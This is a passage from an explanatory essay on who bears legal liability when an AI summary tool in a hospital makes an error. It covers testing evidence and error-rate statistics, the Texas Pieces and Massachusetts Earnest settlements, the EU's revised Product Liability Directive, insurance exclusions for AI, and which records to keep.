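In one version of the story, the hospital graded 300 drafts in February and found no severe errors. It tested the same snapshot and instructions it later deployed, and doctors reviewed every draft. The hospital can argue that it acted as a careful hospital would. The patient's lawyer can reply that 300 clean drafts don't rule out a severe error rate of 1%, and ask what the hospital did about the remaining risk. The hospital would have a good answer if it had run monthly audits and measured the rate at which reviewers caught errors.

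The February test helps the hospital much less if it found a problem. If three drafts listed discontinued drugs as current and the hospital went ahead without fixing the fault, the report may become the patient's best evidence. A hospital might be tempted to skip testing for this reason, but a court can also ask what the hospital should have known.

Suppose the hospital first tests the tool in June, after the injury, and finds stopped drugs listed as current in 2% of drafts. This is good evidence that the tool had the fault, provided nobody changed the model or the product in between, but it doesn't show what the hospital knew in April. The patient would argue that the same test would have found the fault in February. If the true rate was 2%, it almost certainly would have, because 300 drafts would include at least one such error 99.8% of the time.

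A civil claimant normally has to show that their claim is more likely true than not. A test of 300 drafts has a better than 50% chance of finding at least one error only if the error rate is above about 0.23%. If the true rate was only 0.1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the hospital could argue that even a proper test would probably have missed the fault, so skipping it didn't cause the injury. The patient would also have to show that the hospital would have acted on what the test found.

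After an injury, fear that a repair will be used as evidence is a poor reason not to fix the fault. US federal courts and most state courts generally don't let a claimant use a later repair to prove negligence. That protection may not cover the test that revealed the fault, though some hospital safety reviews are confidential by law. Before testing, the hospital should therefore get legal advice on which documents a court might see.

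If nobody ever tests the tool, the hospital and the patient have to argue without knowing its error rate. The hospital can point out that no regulator required a test and that the supplier said the tool was accurate. The patient can point to contract terms instructing the customer to check the tool, and to surveys in which most hospitals said they evaluate their AI tools. Testing it later may be impossible if the developer has retired the model.

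The doctor's position is similar in all three versions. Her name is on the summary, and she could have found the note about the stopped drug. A hospital usually answers for its employees' negligence, but many American doctors are not hospital employees. Her defence is stronger if the hospital gave her three minutes per summary and never told her about this type of error.

The dates also matter for the supplier and developer. If the supplier's own tests found the fault in January and it told no customers, its position is much worse than if it first heard of it in June. The same is true of a developer that left a known weakness out of its model card.

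In finance, an error is more likely to harm the bank using the model. If a loan memo leaves out a broken covenant and the loan goes bad, the bank bears the loss, and whether it can recover the money from the supplier depends largely on their contract. Claims that a bank treated applicants unfairly usually fall under discrimination law, and some of those laws don't require proof of carelessness.

### The Pieces and Earnest settlements

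Regulators can act before anyone proves an injury. The best-known case over generative AI in hospitals involves Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries. At least four large Texas hospitals used the software, and Pieces had recently announced producing more than 5.4 million inpatient summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*.

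Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, Texas's attorney general alleged that the claim was probably inaccurate and might have broken the state's consumer protection law. If the rate was per summary, the 5.4 million summaries contained fewer than 54 severe errors. Showing this by the rule of three would require grading about 300,000 summaries and finding no severe errors, which would take 100,000 hours at 20 minutes per summary.

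The Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces on 18 September 2024, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Pieces must explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean, or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but the settlement included no fine, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. No court ruled on the dispute, so the case doesn't establish the product's real error rate.

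In July 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student-loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for unfair effects on Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. One model used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the state said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required it to set up formal oversight of its models and test them for unfair outcomes. The case ended without a court ruling on the allegations.

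The case against Pieces concerned the accuracy it advertised, while a central allegation against Earnest was that it had not tested. A bank can therefore face enforcement for failing to test a model, even if the supplier made no exaggerated claims.

Earnest's underwriting models were not frontier models, and the Texas case concerned the supplier's advertising rather than any developer's model. It is unclear whether any court or regulator considered a case about a frontier model used in a hospital or bank in 2026. The best-known lawsuits over frontier models were brought by consumers. In August 2025, for example, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had cut its safety testing of GPT-4o to one week to launch before a Google event. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in part that the boy had broken its terms of use.

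### The EU's new product liability rules

Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product.

EU countries have until that date to put the directive into national law, and it isn't clear how many will be on time. A patient generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone. If a country is late, its courts would apply the old national law and interpret it in line with the directive as far as possible.

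Claude Fable 5.2 came out a month before the new rules start to apply. A summary product that a supplier first puts into service in April 2027 should fall under the rules, with the model as one of its components. The supplier would be liable as the manufacturer if the product was defective. The developer could also be liable if the defect was in the model, though it might argue that it isn't because the model was released before the rules applied. Neither can use contract terms to avoid liability to the patient.

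A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts can consider warnings, foreseeable uses and the product's ability to keep learning. Releasing a better model doesn't by itself make the older one defective, which should reassure a supplier that stays with a tested version. Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product. That defence fails if the defect came from an update under their control or from their failure to provide a necessary safety update. A supplier that changes the model in June therefore can't rely on its April version having worked well.

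Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That evidence might include test results that a developer kept out of its model card. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

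A manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This is harder to prove than reasonable care, because the manufacturer's knowledge and budget don't matter. The defence would probably fail for our patient's summary, since anyone with a few hundred patient records could have found the fault. Countries may also refuse to allow this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg have done in the past.

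The directive covers injuries and some damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so it won't help someone whom a bank wrongly refuses a loan. Hospitals mostly remain under national malpractice law, although a hospital that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer. Rewriting a summary tool's instructions so that it recommends treatment might count as a substantial modification.

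### Developers or deployers

Some people want developers to carry more responsibility because developers control the model. Only the developer can inspect the training data or retrain the model, and one correction can protect every hospital that uses it. The American Medical Association argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent the harm. In 2025 the US senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers under product liability rules.

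The argument against holding developers liable is that they don't choose whether their model writes a poem or a medication list, and they can't know that a particular hospital's product leaves out laboratory results. If developers had to pay for every bad use, they might forbid medical work, as Google's 2024 terms did. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits over tools that professionals use if the developers publish a model card and other documentation. America's Federation of State Medical Boards holds doctors responsible for how they use AI in their decisions.

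Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes developers' disclaimers as a way of shifting liability to users. It quotes the lawyer Brenda Leong, who holds that people have some responsibility to understand that the machine is not their doctor. Her view is reasonable for someone who chooses to ask a chatbot about a rash, but our patient never chose the summary tool and may not know it exists.

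Holding only the doctor who signs off responsible for harm is the weakest option. Reviewers miss many errors, and a doctor can't correct the tool for the next patient. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

A better division would assign responsibility to whoever could most easily have found and fixed the fault. If the product never passed the note about the stopped drug to the model, the supplier is mainly at fault. If a developer secretly changes a safeguard and another model starts writing the drafts, the developer should answer for the consequences. The hospital should answer for choosing an unsuitable use or skipping an affordable test. Developers' standard terms instead leave the customer responsible for output from a model it can't inspect. Texas's attorney general also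 divided the responsibility when he announced the Pieces settlement. Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* quotes him saying that AI companies must be open about their products' risks and that hospitals must consider whether the products are appropriate.

### Insurance exclusions for AI

Whoever is responsible for harm also has to be able to pay for it, and some insurers have started to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. One removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, covering claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI.

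Insurers worry that one faulty model could cause claims from thousands of customers at once, for example if a bad update reached every hospital that uses the model on the same day. By contrast, ordinary accidents are mostly independent, so an insurer can predict roughly how many there will be in a year.

Our hospital's malpractice policy matters more than its general liability policy, which often excludes professional services. The bank should check its professional liability and directors' policies. Both institutions should ask their insurers in writing whether they would still cover a claim if AI drafted the document and a person signed it. Both should also ask the supplier for proof of insurance, because a small supplier's promise to pay is worth little without it.

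Some insurers sell separate cover for AI failures. In 2025 Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay when a tool performs well below its initial level. To claim on such a policy, the customer needs a dated record of how the tool performed at the start.

### Records to keep

These records would allow somebody to reconstruct most cases like our patient's:

| Dated record | What it can show |
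|---|---|
| Test plan, list of severe errors and pass mark | Whether the hospital set its standard before it saw the results |
| Test report with snapshot, settings and instructions | Whether the hospital tested the version it used |
| Approval, with the approver's name, the evidence seen and any conditions | Who accepted the risk and what that person knew |
| Contract, usage policy and model card, saved at approval and after each change | What the supplier and developer had promised or warned about |
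| Log of each draft, with its source documents and the model that wrote it | Whether the error came from the notes, the product or the model |
| Signed version, with edits, reviewer and time | Whether the reviewer missed the error or introduced it |
| Notices of changes, with the retest for each | Whether anyone checked the new version |
| Complaints and audit results, with the date someone read them | When the hospital should have known about the fault |

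In our patient's case, the log of the draft would probably be the most useful. If the note about the stopped drug is missing from the source documents that reached the model, the investigation should start with the supplier's connection to the record system. If the note is there but the draft doesn't reflect it, the investigation should next check the model, the instructions and the February test. If the draft was correct and the signed version is wrong, somebody changed it during review.

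The hospital should keep its own copies in a system that records any later edits, because the developer may keep its copies for only 30 days. Under the EU directive, a claim can arise up to ten years after a product reached the market, or 25 years for some injuries that appear slowly. By then the developer will probably have retired the model, so the hospital couldn't run the patient's notes through it again.
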